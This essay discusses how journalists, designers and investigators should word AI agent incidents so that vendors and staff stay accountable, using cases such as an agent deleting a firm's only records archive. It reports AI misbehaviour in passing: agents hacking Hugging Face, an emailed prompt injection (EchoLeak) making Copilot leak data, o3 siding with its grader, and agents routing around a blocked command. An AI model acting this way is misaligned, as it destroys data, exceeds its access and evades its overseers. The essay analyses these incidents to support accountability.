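Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, an advice column from October, quotes the AP as also telling journalists to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. This part of the guidance got less attention, but it is more useful for accountability than the advice to avoid mental verbs, because reporters who follow it have to name the software vendor.

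The columnist Anika Collier Navaroli compares the agents that hacked Hugging Face to a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi, having learned on an earlier trip that the password was a guest's last name and room number. Nobody would say that this child had "escaped containment", so the comparison is a fair criticism of the headlines. But Navaroli explains the child's success by pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation", and motivation is a mental state. The comparison shows that reporters can describe the hack without drama, but not whether they can describe it without attributing motives to the agents.

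Bender and Inie (2026) give the most detailed advice, in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*. They recommend describing systems by their function and giving the active role to people, so that "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT". They would also replace "hallucination" with "undesirable output", "goal" with "success condition", and "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator". They admit that some of these replacements are clunky, but think it is no bad thing if writers have to stop and consider what the technology does.

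Neutral wording can still leave people out. Freire and colleagues note that changing "the model learned" to "the model was trained" isn't enough, because both phrases omit who trained the model and what it was trained on.

### One sentence, three ways

The accounting firm's case shows what is at stake in the choice. Here are three accurate sentences about the lost records.

| Version | What readers learn | What readers don't learn |
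|---|---|---|
| "The AI agent decided to delete the archive because it took the folder to be unused." | Which folder went, and what probably guided the choice | That the agent had a vendor, that someone gave it access, and that there was no backup |
| "The clean-up software has a delete command but no step that checks for a backup." | Why this was likely to happen sooner or later, and what to fix | Why it deleted this folder, and who left out the check |
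| "An engineer let rented software delete files on a server that held the firm's only copy of its records." | Who took the risk, and how the firm could have avoided it | That the software picked the folder itself, and that the vendor could have built in a check |

The second version uses design language but still names nobody. The third mentions the engineer but could be unfair to them, since a reader might think the engineer chose the folder. It also assigns no responsibility to the vendor.

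A fourth sentence, "The archive was deleted during routine maintenance", would satisfy the AP's ban because it attributes no mind to anything. It is also the worst of the four because, like "the candle toppled", it leaves out whoever was responsible.

Two sentences can combine all three: "An AI agent told to free disk space chose to delete the firm's client archive, apparently because the folder was large and unused. The engineer had given it permission to delete anything, its vendor had not built in a backup check, and the firm had no other copy." This account keeps the word "chose" but makes clear that the agent was not solely responsible.

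### Names, voices and the word "I"

Designers can also make the system itself seem less like a person. In their 2026 review, Freire and colleagues list many ways to do this, but few have much evidence behind them.

| Measure | Evidence in the review |
|---|---|
| Removing a human name, informal style and chatty cues together | Tested: people saw the chatbot as less humanlike, but the experiment can't show which cue mattered |
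| Removing expressions of empathy | Tested: made a difference when the chatbot had an explicit chatbot identity, but not when it had a human name |
| Replacing "I" with "the system" | Tested: no overall change in anthropomorphism, and mixed effects on how accurate or risky the system seemed |
| Teaching people to program the system | Tested with students: they felt closer to Alexa afterwards and thought it more intelligent |
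| A short briefing before first use | Proposed |
| Prompting users to edit the chatbot's personality, so that they notice someone made it | Proposed |
| Having the chatbot regularly break character | Proposed |

The last three ideas come from the philosopher Jonathan Birch. The result about Alexa is a reason not to assume that technical knowledge stops people from anthropomorphizing AI. It is consistent with the interviews, in which women who had built their own companions still felt that the companions made choices.

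AI voices have been studied less rigorously. Freire and colleagues report that OpenAI, while testing a voice mode, noticed users talking to the model as if they had a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together". This observation is a reason for concern about attachment, but it didn't come from an experiment.

Some jurisdictions already require labels. New York, for example, makes operators of AI companions remind users every three hours during long conversations that they are not communicating with a human. Freire and colleagues doubt that disclosure is enough by itself, because people may keep responding to a chatbot as if it were a person even when they know it isn't.

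The tests in the table measured things such as how humanlike a chatbot seemed, and none measured whom people hold accountable. Making a chatbot less humanlike does not necessarily make the company more accountable. Freire and colleagues similarly write that designers should judge a measure by the harm it is meant to prevent. Claims of feeling are the easiest to drop, since a clean-up agent can do its job just as well without them.

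For the accounting firm's agent, changing "I" to "the system" matters less than changing the rest of the sentence. "The system will delete the archive folder, since it is large and unused" sounds just as well researched as the version with "I". The vendor would do better to have ordinary code print what the software had and had not checked: the folder's size, the date someone last opened it, and "backup: not checked". An engineer might have stopped after seeing that the software hadn't checked for a backup.

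### What an incident report has to record

After an accident, investigators need records to establish what the system did and what people did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework that borrows from aviation and other fields where investigators trace a chain of causes. The framework has three groups of causes. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent had. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action.

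Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but they result from the other two. Ezell and colleagues also use the term for observable flaws in what an agent does, without assuming that the agent has humanlike cognition. An investigator can therefore write "the agent overlooked the missing backup" without taking a position on whether machines have minds, but then has to ask why the agent overlooked it.

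| Cause | Question about the deleted records | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Did a recent update remove a safety check? | Exact version, change log, training documents |
| Contextual factor | What did the engineer ask for, and what could the agent delete? | The instruction, the tools, the account's permissions |
| Cognitive error | Did the agent miss the lack of a backup, or notice it and go ahead? | Commands, outputs, written reasoning |
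| Human decision | Who approved the permissions, and had anyone objected? | Approvals, earlier alerts, staff messages |

The last row is an addition to Ezell and colleagues' framework. One of the aviation schemes they draw on has separate levels for unsafe supervision and organisational influence, but their three groups have no separate place for either. Investigators who collect only the machine's records will tend to find the machine's mistakes rather than people's. For example, a complete log of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not show why OpenAI's staff resumed testing on July 7.

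Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what a report should contain and what a company should keep in case investigators ask. The report would give the exact version of the system, a description of its tools, and logs with private information removed. The company would keep the full inputs and outputs of every component, along with details such as how the agent got access to a tool and what state the tool was in before and after.

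Their example of what happens without such records is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data. Outsiders can't tell from the public information whether Copilot failed to detect that the instructions were malicious or detected it and followed them anyway. Those are different faults, and fixing one might not fix the other.

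Companies also delete records after a set period. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and some customers could arrange for it to keep none. The researchers accept a limited default because of privacy and cost, but want companies to keep logs longer for risky uses. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach about three months after it happened, when logs kept for only 30 days would already have been deleted.

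### Naming someone beforehand

A company can also name a responsible person before it deploys an agent. Freire and colleagues argue that identifiable people need to be responsible for important decisions in organisations, and that phrases such as "the AI decided" tend to obscure this responsibility. They suggest calling these systems "agentic tools" to convey that the systems can act on their own while people remain responsible.

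Assigning responsibility early can prevent harm. If one of the accounting firm's managers had signed a form accepting responsibility for whatever the agent deleted, that manager would have had a strong motive to ask about backups. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this active responsibility. After an accident, the clients would also know who owed them an explanation.

The company might name a scapegoat. The engineer who signed off would be the convenient choice, and would become one of Elish's moral crumple zones, a person blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. A named person therefore needs the authority to refuse the deployment and to stop the agent, and enough time and information to use that authority. Naming someone also shouldn't replace the company's own liability. The argument for naming someone rests mostly on common sense, since none of the experiments on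 blame tested whether doing so in advance makes an organisation more careful.

### Does banning mental language hide something real?

A strict ban on saying that a model has a goal would make it hard for writers to say that it has the wrong one. OpenAI's o3, for example, increasingly sided with its grader over OpenAI's leaders as training went on. "Success condition" is a good name for a target that a person sets, such as 40 gigabytes of free space, but not for something the system pursues although nobody meant it to.

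Avoiding anthropomorphic wording can also make warnings less useful. Suppose the vendor knows that its agent often tries other methods when a command fails. It could warn customers, "If you block the delete command, the agent may look for another way to free space." An engineer who reads that knows to restrict the whole account. A less anthropomorphic warning, such as "The software may produce undesirable outputs," would be almost useless to the engineer.

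Ezell and colleagues are careful not to assume that an agent has a humanlike mind, but they still want developers to record what it was "likely trying to achieve" when it used a tool. Investigators would probably struggle without this information.

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that the vocabulary of rogue agents and breakouts misdirects public concern and derails law and policy. Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, writes that describing machines in human terms can exaggerate the threat. They may well be right about "rogue", which suggests rebellion, although the word didn't stop officials from investigating OpenAI. The objection is weaker for a phrase like "tried another method", because somebody can check that claim against a log.

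Using both kinds of description answers most of the objection, provided that writers use mental terms carefully. A claim about a goal should help predict what the system will do next, as Summerfield and colleagues' demand for counts and control conditions implies. By that standard, a report could say "the agent was trying to free space" but not "the agent was eager to help". Writers also have to describe the human decisions in comparable detail. Otherwise, a company could discuss its model's motives at length, barely mention its managers, and claim to have covered both.

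Some indirect evidence suggests that readers can accept a description of an AI as making decisions and still hold people responsible. In Carro and Lagnado's stories, the autonomous AI "decided" to hack a bank, yet participants blamed the careless developer more than the AI. Nobody seems to have directly compared a combined description with the alternatives. An inexpensive experiment could do this by giving separate groups the different sentences about the deleted records and having each group rate the agent, the engineer and the vendor on separate scales.

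Headlines are the hard part because they have room for only one or two clauses. But 11 words are enough to attribute an action to AI agents and also include whose agents they were and what the staff had done: "OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face after staff resumed a flagged test."
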